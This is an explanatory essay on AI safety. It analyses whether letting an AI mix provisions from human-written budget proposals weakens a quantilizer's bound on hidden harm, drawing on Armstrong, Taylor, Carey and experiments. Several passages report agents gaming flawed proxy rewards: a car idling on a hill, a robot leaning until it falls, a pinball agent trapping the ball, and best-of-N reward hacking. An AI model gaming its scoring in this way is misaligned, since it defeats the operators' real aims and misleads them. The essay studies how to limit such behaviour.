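# Choosing among recombined human proposals: how the option space grows and what happens to a quantilizer's guarantee

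## An AI that may only choose among human proposals

Much research on AI safety deals with systems that are very good at reaching a goal that is slightly wrong. One way to limit the damage is to restrict what such a system may do, instead of trying to perfect the goal. For example, an AI that helps to govern could be allowed only to pick one complete policy proposal from a set written by people. A looser rule lets the AI take the proposals apart and join, say, the tax rule of one to the spending rule of another.

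The looser version adds an enormous number of options, nearly all of them policies that nobody proposed. It also casts doubt on a mathematical guarantee about the harm that a *quantilizer* can do. A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the better options on a list instead of always taking the one it rates highest. Researchers have proved general theorems about quantilizers, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of mixed human proposals, so any answer for mixtures has to be worked out from those theorems.

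### Why anyone would confine an AI to a menu

Suppose a government asks an AI to design its budget, and the AI's idea of a good budget is nearly right. It counts income, health and growth, but not the independence of the courts, which nobody thought to include. A mediocre AI will stay close to existing budgets, which fund the courts as usual, but a brilliant one will search far more options. If cutting the courts' funding frees money for the things it does count, it will find that budget and recommend it.

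Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They use a humanoid robot to illustrate informally how the danger comes from competence. A robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless and harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, probably causing a catastrophe. Their first theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences an objective must carry for a fully capable agent to pursue it safely, and they argue that this amount is astronomical in a complex world. Their second, more hopeful theorem shows that however little information the designer conveys, some objective, combined with some degree of restraint that keeps the agent near a set of harmless policies, does better than the harmless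 policies alone.

Neither theorem applies directly to budgets. The first assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, but two budgets that differ by one small grant are about equally good. The second proves that a right amount of restraint exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Still, the theorems make a reasonable case for keeping a capable agent near something known to be tolerable.

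Restricting an AI to a menu of human proposals is a crude way to limit the harm it can do. Whatever its values are, an AI that can only pick from ten proposals written by people can do no worse than the worst of them, but also no better than the best. Human authorship doesn't make a proposal good. People have written some dreadful constitutions, and a menu that includes one offers little protection against an AI that mistakenly prefers it.

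### Armstrong's advisor and his set answers

The idea goes back at least to two 2015 posts by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who was working on "low impact" AI. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes the aim as a powerful AI that will not change the world extensively even if somebody gives it a dangerous goal. An AI that changes nothing is useless, so Armstrong looked for narrow exceptions that would allow some useful effects.

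*The AI, the best human advisor* describes one such exception. A sealed box holds the AI and a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain. The box sends out one message, which the emulation writes if the AI sends nothing. The AI's objective penalizes any evidence that it ever ran. With that penalty alone, the AI would copy whatever the emulation would have sent, and the operators would gain nothing.

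Armstrong measures that evidence only after assuming that the advice succeeded. Suppose the operators want ten million dollars within a year. The emulation, with three subjective weeks to think, has perhaps a 0.1% chance of giving advice that gets them the money, while the AI could do so almost every time. The AI needs a message that works and that the emulation might also have sent, with a probability of at least 0.01% given that the operators did become rich. Armstrong hoped that such an AI would always give the best advice a human could ever give. He meant to exclude messages with a hidden payload, such as code that releases self-replicating machines into the universe, which a sensible person with three weeks to think would almost certainly never write.

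One commenter pointed out that a threshold allowing more improbable advice makes the advice more effective, but also leaves more room for advice that makes the investor rich through a market crash or a civil war. Another asked why anybody should regard the emulated human as safe. The reply was only that an emulation is unlikely to be able to start, with a single message, a process that takes over the universe. That rules out the end of the world but not a ruinous policy, which is the more ordinary danger when the advice concerns a budget.

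In October of the same year, Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, dropped the emulation. It had served only to make it credible that something other than the AI produced the message, and a chatbot with a large stock of human responses could do the same for short messages. Some questions don't even need the chatbot. Suppose the question is which of a thousand stocks will rise the most in the coming year. Without the AI, a simple program names a stock at random, so the base rate for each stock is exactly 1 in 1,000. With the AI, the output is still the name of one stock from the same list. This rules out every other message, whereas the emulation scheme ruled out those that no human would plausibly send. A choice among a thousand names also carries only about ten bits of information, which leaves very little room for a hidden payload.

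Armstrong later added a variant in which people online submit answers and the AI selects the best of them. If the AI is off, a random answer wins. This is almost the final form of the restriction to human proposals. Ryan Carey, in a comment below the post, called it the "multiple choice AI" and thought it the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behaviour. He also suggested letting the AI search the whole space of solutions and then choose the nearest behaviour that somebody had proposed. Paul Christiano was less enthusiastic about Armstrong's method. He thought operators could penalize side effects and unhumanlike output directly, by testing whether an observer can tell the AI's work from a person's, without limiting themselves to multiple-choice questions. Carey noted that Christiano preferred a more elaborate combination of imitation and optimization, which Christiano describes in *Mimicry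 and meeting halfway*.

None of them discussed combining parts of different answers. The question hardly comes up when each answer is the name of a stock, which has no parts to exchange, but a budget has many parts.

### Score, hidden cost and the quantilizer

Picking the best answer from a short list is still maximizing. A quantilizer maximizes less strongly, as an invented example shows. A town has a river that floods, and five residents have each written a plan. The AI gives each plan a *score*, which is its estimate of the plan's value and may be wrong. Here the score is the damage avoided in the town minus the expense. A plan's *hidden cost* is the harm the score leaves out, and it is never negative. One of the plans is a levee, which would push water onto a village downstream, and the AI does not count that harm.

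| Plan | Score | Hidden cost | Score minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee along the town bank | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Flood meadow upstream | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Raised houses | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Pumps | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Warning sirens | 3 | 0 | 3 |

An AI that maximizes the score builds the levee, and the region gets a net value of 3. The alternative is to pick a plan at random. That requires a *base distribution*, a set of probabilities over the options that is meant to represent ordinarily safe choices. If each plan has a one-in-five chance, the average score is 6.2 and the average hidden cost is 1.2, for an average net value of 5.

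A quantilizer draws at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the base distribution. With *q* at 0.4, it keeps the top two plans, the levee and the meadow, and picks either with equal probability. The average score rises to 8.5 and the average hidden cost to 3, for a net value of 5.5. The hidden cost is now 2.5 times that of the lottery, which is exactly the theoretical maximum of 1/*q*. Whether the quantilizer does better than the lottery depends on the hidden costs, which the AI cannot see. If the levee had done 10 units of harm downstream, the plain lottery would have had the higher net value, at 4.2 against 3.5.

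Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers under that name in a paper for a 2016 workshop. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, if the base distribution reflects how likely a human is to take each action. When the fraction *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over whatever the base distribution includes. We can measure how hard the agent selects by its *bits of selection*, the base-2 logarithm of 1/*q*. Keeping the best half is one bit, and keeping the top two plans out of five is about 1.3 bits.

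*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives a reason to trust the base distribution. It separates an explicit reward from an implicit one, much as this report separates score from hidden cost. The people who specify the score may forget some possible failures, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The hidden harm of familiar choices is therefore limited, but that of unfamiliar choices may not be. Carey also shows that if the effects omitted from the score can be good or bad without limit, only pure imitation keeps any bound on the losses. The quantilizer gets its advantage from the assumption that hidden costs are never negative, which a real policy could violate.

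LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion site where much of this work appeared, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for open-ended behaviour, because nobody can list everything a person might do and give each action the right probability. A short menu of written proposals removes that obstacle, since the operators need only the list, a score for each proposal and a way to choose at random.

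### Ten proposals on twenty matters

The rest of the argument uses one example. Ten authors each write a complete budget law for the same society. Every *proposal* settles the same 20 matters, including taxation, spending, borrowing and the auditor's powers, and the part that settles one matter is a *provision*. The ten proposals form the *pool*. A *package* is any full set of 20 provisions, whether they come from one proposal or several, and a *recombined package* draws on at least two proposals. In general there are *k* proposals with *n* provisions each; here *k* is 10 and *n* is 20.

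Suppose Author 3 proposes a flat income tax of 20% and leaves pensions to private saving. Author 7 proposes an income tax that rises to 50% on the highest incomes, with much of the revenue going to a public pension for every retired resident. One recombined package takes its spending rule from Author 7 and its tax rule and other 18 provisions from Author 3. No human proposed this package as a whole, although a human wrote each of its provisions.

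If the AI must choose a whole proposal, the natural base distribution, the *whole-proposal base*, gives each of the ten a probability of one in ten. If it may mix provisions from different proposals, the simplest counterpart, the *recombined base*, draws each provision independently from the pool, so that all 10<sup>20</sup> packages are equally likely.

There is a strong case for letting the AI mix provisions from different proposals, because no author is best on everything. If merit were scattered evenly and independently over the ten authors, the chance that a single one of them had the best provision on all 20 matters would be 1 in 10<sup>19</sup>. In reality merit is more concentrated than that, but an expert on taxation may still have a poor idea of how to appoint auditors, and a whole-proposal rule forces the society to take both or neither. Legislatures amend bills clause by clause,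 and most people would think it perverse to forbid this. Novelty alone does not prove harm. Taylor made this point in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an earlier post about a machine that makes burritos and must stay close to the burritos people make. Every new method of cooking produces burritos that were improbable under the old methods, most of them are harmless, and a machine that avoided them all could end up unable to act.

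But nobody wrote or defended the mixture. Author 7 proposed the pension assuming a 50% top tax rate. If the same pension is combined with a 20% flat tax, the state may have to borrow every year to pay it. If the AI's score covers only the next ten years and the debt comes due in twenty, the score leaves out the harm. This is an *interaction cost*, a hidden cost that arises only when certain provisions are combined. An *additive cost* is a sum of separate costs, one for each provision, and each provision brings its own share into any package it joins. The author and critics of a whole proposal have at least had a chance to notice clashes between its parts. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* gives a related warning that one item may be only slightly unnatural while a series of such items is very unnatural. The comparison with legislatures is also weaker than it first appears,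 because members vote on the amended bill and have to answer for it, whereas an AI could assemble a package that no person had considered as a whole before it took effect.

Armstrong's own safeguard gives a rough sense of how far apart the two rules are. He advised restricting the scheme to events with a probability above about 1 in 10,000, because odd things start to happen below that. The chance of randomly drawing the best of the ten whole proposals is 1 in 10, well above his limit, while the chance of drawing the best package from the recombined base is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, far below it. Armstrong never applied the limit to mixtures, and a quantilizer does not have to pick the single best package, so the comparison is inconclusive by itself. It remains to be asked whether the quantilizer's guarantee holds when its base distribution covers mixtures, and whether an AI that can assemble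 any of 10<sup>20</sup> packages from human parts is still choosing among human proposals or has begun to write its own policy.

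## How many packages recombination makes reachable

The figure of 10<sup>20</sup> packages assumes the loosest mixing rule, which lets the AI settle each of the 20 matters with any author's provision. Stricter rules leave far fewer packages, sometimes few enough for a committee to read. The counts below come from elementary combinatorics, not from published results about AI.

### What each kind of mixing allows

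Under free choice, the AI has ten options for the first matter, and each can go with any of ten options for the second, which makes 100 pairs. Every further matter multiplies the total by ten, so *k* proposals of *n* provisions give *k*<sup>*n*</sup> packages. A computer that listed a billion packages a second would need nearly 3,200 years to list all 10<sup>20</sup>. Most packages don't resemble any of the ten proposals. On average, a package drawn at random has two provisions from each author and draws on about nine of the ten.

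The French writer Raymond Queneau published a book of poems on this principle in 1961. It consists of ten sonnets of fourteen lines, with the pages cut so that each of the 140 lines is on its own slip, as *A Hundred Thousand Billion Bots* explains. A reader can combine any of the ten first lines with any of the ten second lines and so on, for a total of 10<sup>14</sup> poems. Reading them all at one a minute would take nearly 200 million years, according to *a hundred thousand billion poems* (2021), a post on the blog Math with Bad Drawings. The ten budgets have six more places to fill than the sonnets, so they allow a million times as many combinations. Queneau wrote all ten sonnets himself and gave them the same rhymes so that the lines would fit together, whereas the people who write rival budgets have no reason to make their provisions interchangeable.

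If the AI may also leave a matter out, each matter has an eleventh option, which is to have no rule. The count becomes 11<sup>20</sup>, or about 6.7 × 10<sup>20</sup>, including an empty law.

A much narrower rule allows a single cut. The provisions stay in a fixed order, and the AI joins the first part of one proposal to the remaining part of another. It has ten choices for the first author, nine for the second and 19 places to cut, so there are 10 × 9 × 19 = 1,710 mixtures. With exactly two cuts there are 138,510, and if the AI may make any number of cuts from zero to 19, the total is 10<sup>20</sup> again.

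Another narrow rule starts from one proposal and lets the AI replace at most one provision. The AI can keep the proposal as it is or replace its provision on one of 20 matters with the version from one of nine other authors, which gives 1 + 20 × 9 = 181 packages. Allowing two replacements adds 190 pairs of matters with 81 ways to fill each pair, for a total of 15,571. These limits hold only if every change starts from a proposal as its author wrote it. If the AI may keep amending the result, 20 single replacements are enough to reach any package.

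The table shows what happens to each count if the proposals have 40 provisions instead of 20.

| Rule | Formula | 20 matters | 40 matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proposals only | *k* | 10 | 10 |
| At most one replacement in a given proposal | 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) | 181 | 361 |
| One cut between two proposals | *k*(*k* − 1)(*n* − 1) | 1,710 | 3,510 |
| At most two replacements in a given proposal | 1 + *n*(*k* − 1) + *n*(*n* − 1)(*k* − 1)²/2 | 15,571 | 63,541 |
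| Free mixing of any two proposals | *k*(*k* − 1)(2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2)/2 | about 47 million | about 49 trillion |
| Free choice | *k*<sup>*n*</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Free choice with omissions | (*k* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> | 6.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>41</sup> |

The counts for one cut and for one or two replacements are polynomial in *n*, so they grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of matters. Doubling the length of the proposals roughly doubles or quadruples these counts. The last three counts are exponential, because each additional matter multiplies them by about the same factor. Limiting the number of authors in a package slows this growth much less than limiting the number of changes, because even with only two authors, the AI makes a separate choice on every matter.

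### Duplicates, clashes and an eleventh proposal

These figures assume that the authors wrote 200 different provisions and that provisions on different matters can always be legally combined. Real budgets would overlap a lot, since most of their authors would start from the existing law. Identical provisions count as one option, so the number of packages is the number of distinct options on each matter, multiplied together. If all ten authors copied the existing law on the same half of the matters and all differed on the rest, there would be 10<sup>10</sup> packages. If they split into three camps on every matter, there would be 3<sup>20</sup>, or about 3.5 billion.

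Legal clashes can rule out most packages and still leave far too many to read. Suppose that one author forbids all borrowing and another pays for a railway with government bonds. No law can contain both provisions, but excluding the pair removes only one package in a hundred, because a tenth of the packages forbid borrowing and a tenth of those include the railway. Now suppose that 1% of all pairs of provisions by different authors clash, scattered at random. An average package contains 171 such pairs, so about 0.99<sup>171</sup>, or 18%, of packages would have no clash. If the rate were 10%, one or two trillion packages would survive.

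The effect of a new proposal depends heavily on the rule. If the AI must choose a whole proposal, adding an eleventh increases the number of options by a tenth. Under free choice, the eleventh proposal multiplies the number of packages by 1.1<sup>20</sup>, or about 6.7, and about 85% of the resulting packages contain at least one of its provisions. Doubling the pool from 10 proposals to 20 multiplies the number of packages by just over a million.

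So operators who allow mixing should be more careful about whom they admit to the pool. An extreme proposal that the AI would never choose as a whole can still supply one provision to a package it does choose.

### More packages than anyone can evaluate

Similar numbers appear in the economics of innovation. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate new ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form.

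*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, illustrates the argument with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, 49 new ideas join the stock. The 149 ideas then make another 6,076 untested pairs, and the process repeats. The stock grows slowly at first, but in the sixth period researchers face 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs a million dollars, the output of the United States in 2020 would pay for only 21 million of them. From then on, growth depends on the resources available for testing and hardly at all on the supply of ideas.

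The number of possible budget packages stays the same when the AI returns a recombined package to the pool, because that package contains no new provisions. But the number exceeds the limit from the start. Even at one dollar per package, reviewing all 10<sup>20</sup> would cost nearly five million times US GDP in 2020.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) thinks the number of combinations matters even if most are worthless, because people use only the best one they find. He repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations must be like chicken ice cream. In one version of his model, the value of each combination is an independent draw from an exponential distribution, in which high values quickly become rare. The expected value of the best draw then grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. The best of ten is worth about 2.9 times the average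 on expectation, and the best of 10<sup>20</sup> about 47 times. Budget packages share provisions, so their values are not independent and the real gap would be smaller. An AI would also pick the package with the highest score, and a package can score highest because its value was overestimated.

An AI need not test every combination if it can predict which ones are worth testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, used a growth model to explore how this use of AI could speed up discovery. Faster search doesn't solve a government's problem of checking the options, because people can read ten proposals before the AI chooses but not 10<sup>20</sup> packages. They could instead read only the package it picks, which is no longer than any other budget, but it may be hard to judge. Bardhi and Callander, in *Recombinant Search*, model research that combines two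 fields of knowledge, and find that predicting how a new idea will turn out generally requires considering all the ideas explored before. If the same is true of budgets, a reviewer can't judge a mixture only by comparing it with the closest proposal.

On the other hand, all 10<sup>20</sup> packages are made from only 200 human-written provisions. If each hidden cost came from a single provision, reviewers could check every package by reading 200 short texts. If it took two provisions to cause harm, they would have 19,000 pairs to consider. Of these, 1,900 already appear together in a human proposal and 17,100 are new. Twenty reviewers who each checked ten new pairs a day would finish in 86 working days. There are 1.14 million groups of three provisions and about 1.55 billion groups of five. The difficulty of checking therefore depends much more on how many provisions it takes to cause harm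 than on the total number of packages.

### Cutting the proposals into smaller pieces

These counts depend on what the AI may treat as a piece. Suppose that each provision has five clauses of 50 words, so that a proposal is 5,000 words long. If the AI may choose each clause separately, there are 100 choices to make and 10<sup>100</sup> possible laws. If it may choose each word separately, taking it from the same position in any of the ten proposals, there are 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible texts, nearly all gibberish.

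An AI that may also rearrange the words can write any law whose vocabulary occurs somewhere in the pool. If it may rearrange letters, it can write any text, including a budget that all ten authors would have opposed. Every piece would still come from a human proposal, so the AI would be following the rule, but the rule would no longer restrict what it writes.

Omitting words can reverse a proposal's meaning without any rearranging. Suppose all ten proposals contain the sentence "The minister may not dismiss the auditor." An AI that may omit single words can delete "not" and give the minister the power that every author withheld. Governors of Wisconsin have made new law in a similar way, using a partial veto that lets them strike words and digits from spending bills.

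*Copy Is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023) applies this principle in a language model that writes fluent new text by copying phrases from existing documents, falling back on single words or parts of words when no phrase fits. In the paper's example, the model continues a sentence about the film *Dune* with three copied phrases, joined by "Before", "that" and a comma. When the model drew on Wikipedia articles, human judges preferred its text to a standard model's in 48% of comparisons and preferred the standard model's in 28%. Because it can fall back on single words, the model is not limited to text that can be assembled from copied phrases.

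Two papers offer some evidence on how long pieces must be before having to reuse them becomes a real restriction. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) compared human-written Wikipedia text with a separate collection of 103 million words from the same source. Only 6% of the two-word sequences were new, but 31% of the three-word sequences were. In text written by language models, sequences of more than six words were almost always new. Similarly, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports that 93% of the ten-unit sequences written by the model Pythia did not occur in its training data. A rule that every pair of neighbouring words must come from existing text would therefore block very little of what people normally write, while the same rule for ten-word sequences would block most new writing.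 Ten budgets contain far fewer words than Wikipedia, so for them the rule would become restrictive at shorter lengths.

In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) used this dependence on length to measure originality. They set a minimum length, search the web for matching snippets at least that long, and record the share of a text's words outside all the matches. This share never falls as the minimum length increases, and their index is the sum of the shares across lengths. Professional writers scored 66.2% higher on average than the language models tested, most of which are now several generations old. For a rule about human material, the method matters more than the ranking because the same text can be almost entirely reused at one length and almost entirely new at another.

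Even whole sentences can change their meaning when they move. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied programs that summarize news articles using only sentences or parts of sentences from the article. They asked people to check 1,600 such summaries and found at least one problem in 30% of them. One article reported that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb Mount Everest, and separately that an expedition would remove rubbish from the mountain. A summary joined the two fragments, so the climbers appeared to have died while cleaning up. Most problems were milder, such as a "he" or a "but" that had lost its context, and only about 5% of the summaries said something the article did not support. The copied pieces were accurate in themselves, so the problems came from what the programs had placed around them or left out.

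The study also compared ways of choosing the pieces. Taking the first three sentences, which keeps the original text together, produced the fewest problems. Two systems that chose pieces to maximize word overlap with a reference summary produced the most. News summaries are very different from budgets, but this is at least mild evidence that selecting fragments for a high score makes bad combinations more likely.

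### Averages, rewriting and authorship

The AI could also average proposals instead of selecting pieces from them. If Author 3 wants a top tax rate of 20% and Author 7 wants 50%, the AI could set it at 35%, which neither author proposed. The number of possible laws no longer depends on *k*<sup>*n*</sup>. If the AI may choose any whole percentage from 20 to 50, it has 31 options from two proposals, and if it may use decimals, the number depends on where it rounds. An average can be unreasonable even though it lies between two values that people proposed. For example, if one author would spend 100 million on a bridge and another would spend nothing, spending 50 million would leave the bridge unfinished.

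Rewriting removes the limit on the number of reachable packages. An AI that may edit the transitions between provisions, or restate them in consistent language, can produce any text it regards as equivalent to the original. Nobody can count the possible results in advance, and the protection depends on the AI's judgement of what counts as the same rule.

The mathematician Henri Poincaré would probably have agreed that an AI which only selects can sometimes be an author. He wrote, "To invent, I have said, is to choose" (quoted in *Henri Poincaré*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles). He added that "choose" was perhaps not quite the right word, because it suggests a buyer looking through samples, and in mathematics there would be too many to examine in a lifetime.

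We can roughly locate the change by comparing how many choices the AI makes with how much text people supply for each. If it selects a whole proposal, it makes one choice and an author supplies all 5,000 words. If it selects provisions, it makes 20 choices of 250 words each, and if it selects single words, it makes 5,000 choices. A clause is usually the shortest piece that still states a rule, so an AI that combines shorter pieces is writing the rules itself. An AI that combines whole provisions writes no rules, but it alone decides which 20 provisions will operate together.

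## The quantilizer's guarantee when it chooses whole proposals

If the AI must choose a budget exactly as its author wrote it, it can't create an untested combination, and Taylor's guarantee applies directly. The proof is only a few lines long and shows which assumptions the guarantee depends on.

### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer sorts the options from the highest score to the lowest, then goes down the list, adding up their probabilities under the base distribution until the total reaches *q*. If an option would push the total past *q*, only the part of its probability needed to reach *q* counts. The quantilizer divides the counted probabilities by *q*, so that they sum to one, and gives every other option a probability of zero. For example, each of the five flood plans has a base probability of 0.2. With *q* at 0.3, all of the levee's probability counts, so the levee ends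 up with 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. Only half of the meadow's probability counts, so the meadow gets the remaining third.

Write *p*(*a*) for the base probability of an option *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The first step of the proof is that no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*

An option above the cutoff has exactly this probability, one that straddles the cutoff has less, and one below it has none. Carey (2019) calls this the quantilizer property in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

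The second step brings in the hidden cost *c*(*a*). The expected hidden cost is the sum, over all options, of each option's probability times its cost. Because no cost is negative, replacing *Q*(*a*) with the larger *p*(*a*)/*q* can never make the sum smaller:

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

The last sum is the base distribution's expected hidden cost, so the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that. The limit is ten times the base distribution's expected hidden cost when the quantilizer keeps the top 10%, and 100 times when it keeps the top 1%, as MIRI notes in its summary of Taylor's paper.

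The proof assumes nothing about the hidden cost except that it is never negative, so the operators don't need to know what the harms are or which options cause them. It also assumes nothing about the score, so the bound would hold even if an enemy had written the scoring program. But the bound only limits harm relative to the base distribution, so if the base is already dangerous, the quantilizer can be several times more dangerous.

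### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that no rule has a higher expected score than the quantilizer while keeping the expected hidden cost to at most 1/*q* times the base's, whatever the hidden cost turns out to be.

To see why, suppose a rule picks the pumps with a probability greater than *p*(pumps)/*q*, and the pumps are the only plan with a hidden cost. The rule's expected hidden cost is then more than 1/*q* times the base's, which breaks the guarantee. The same argument works for every other option, so any rule with the guarantee must keep the probability of each option *a* at or below *p*(*a*)/*q*. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score possible within those limits, because it gives the best-scoring option as much probability as its limit allows, then the second best, and so on until no probability is left.

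This result matters only when the operators know nothing about where the hidden costs lie. Operators who knew about the village downstream would rule out the levee and build the meadow, for a net value of 8, which is more than any quantilizer in the example achieves.

The ceilings also explain why a quantilizer has to choose at random. Carey points out that many systems combine imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two, and such a system can settle on a single action. If the possible actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, so the loss has no ceiling. The loss also has no ceiling for any option that the base distribution leaves out.

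The guarantee does not tell the operators how small to make *q*. If they can estimate the average hidden cost of the base, perhaps from the record of past plans, they can divide it by *q* and subtract the result from the average score of the options they would keep. For the five flood plans, whose average hidden cost is 1.2, the calculation gives these results:

| *q* | Plans kept | Average score | Maximum expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net value |
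|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The best guarantee comes from keeping three plans. Below that, the possible harm grows faster than the score.

The effect of stricter selection depends on which outputs the score gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs and two flawed scores. The first score overrates bad outputs that are rare under the base distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the true value rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on a single bad output. The second score makes its largest error on an output that is already common, so stricter selection lowers the true value from the start. Operators who see only the scores cannot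 tell which case they are in.

### Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee

The hidden effects discussed so far have all been harmful, but a budget can also do good that its score leaves out. For example, a school-building programme may bring benefits only after the ten years that the AI counts.

Carey extends the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits are possible but limited. If no option has a hidden benefit greater than *b*, and the base distribution has an average hidden loss of *h*, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most *h*/*q* + (1/*q* − 1)*b*. With *h* at 1 and *q* at 0.1, this bound is 10 if there are no hidden benefits and 19 if they can be as large as 1. The bound rises because hidden benefits can offset part of the harm in the average. For example, if nine of ten budgets each have a hidden benefit of 1 and the tenth has a hidden harm of 19, the average loss is only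 1, but an AI that picks the tenth budget loses 19.

If *b* has no limit, the loss has no limit either. Taylor noticed a version of this problem. According to MIRI, her paper shows that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

The reverse case is that harms are limited but benefits are not. Suppose that no flood plan can do more than 6 units of hidden harm, and that the average loss is still 1.2. Always building the levee guarantees a net value of at least 9 − 6 = 3, and choosing by lottery guarantees 6.2 − 1.2 = 5. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.4 guarantees only 2.5. The levee and the meadow might both do 6 units of harm, while a large hidden benefit from the sirens keeps the average loss at 1.2. Carey concludes that in this case either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee. (The theorem says that no strategy can guarantee more than either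 of them, but the proof supports only the weaker claim that none can guarantee more than the better of the two.)

Budgets probably fit the quantilizer's assumption better than the alternatives. One bad law can bankrupt a state or destroy its courts, but it is hard to imagine a budget doing as much uncounted good. Still, *b* is unlikely to be zero, so the simple factor of 1/*q* is somewhat optimistic.

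### What happened in experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of a quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and one faulty tile that displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty tile and earned less than 0.04 per step on average. The paper's version of a quantilizer explored the grid, picked a random tile from those whose displayed reward exceeded a threshold, and stayed on it. With four good tiles, it earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. A random choice among the four good tiles and the faulty one would earn 0.72 on average. With one good tile, the quantilizer earned between 0.05 and 0.38.

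These averages come from 100 runs, and results varied widely between runs. An agent that stays on one tile gets either a good result or almost nothing. Similarly, a government that enacts one budget gets the outcome of a single draw, not the average.

Carey ran more complex tests on three simulated tasks, with human demonstrations as the base distribution. In each task, the agents received a proxy, a measure that only roughly matched the true aim. The quantilizer ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and learned to copy those in the top fraction.

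| Task | Proxy | True aim | Demonstrations | Quantilizer compared with plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Finish quickly | 901 | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: control a one-legged robot | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score without trapping the ball | 380 | Somewhat worse |

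The agents that maximized the proxy all exploited flaws in it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward until it fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than these agents on all three tasks.

But on two of the three tasks, the operators would have done better to copy the demonstrations without any selection. The abstract's claim that quantilization beats the baselines is therefore true only if imitation isn't counted as a baseline. The single clear success came from copying the best 1% of the Hopper demonstrations, about 38 of them. That is a much stricter selection than the 12.5% to 50% given in the paper's description of its methods. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, and the quantilizer did not beat imitation there. This is consistent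 with the theorem, which limits hidden harm but doesn't promise an improvement.

Carey suggests that practice may fall short of theory because the agents had only a sample of the base distribution and learned to copy it only approximately. Neither problem arises with ten written budgets, since the AI has the exact probability of each one and can adopt a budget without learning to imitate it.

A search found no direct test of a quantilizer from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have tested close relatives. The most common is best-of-*N* sampling, in which a language model writes *N* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the *N*, and the chance of that is at most *N* times its base probability. The method therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer, with *N* in place of 1/*q*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block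 and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-*N* sampling on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. As *N* grew, accuracy first rose and then fell, because the top-scoring answer was increasingly often a wrong one that the scoring model had overrated.

Choosing more softly among the candidates may not help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test on models that control robots. The system drew one of 75 candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The benefit was modest, and no single degree of softness gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of scoring error. Everitt and colleagues had given a simple example of how soft selection can fail, in which many different actions lead to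 the same overrated state, so a random choice among actions will usually end up there.

The most similar method comes from *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026). It starts with a safe behaviour and an optimized one, and caps the probability of each action at a multiple of its probability under the safe behaviour. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which can lift some of them above the cap again. The operators state how much risk they will accept, and the method raises the multiple until records of the safe behaviour, reweighted to represent the new behaviour, suggest that the risk would exceed that level.

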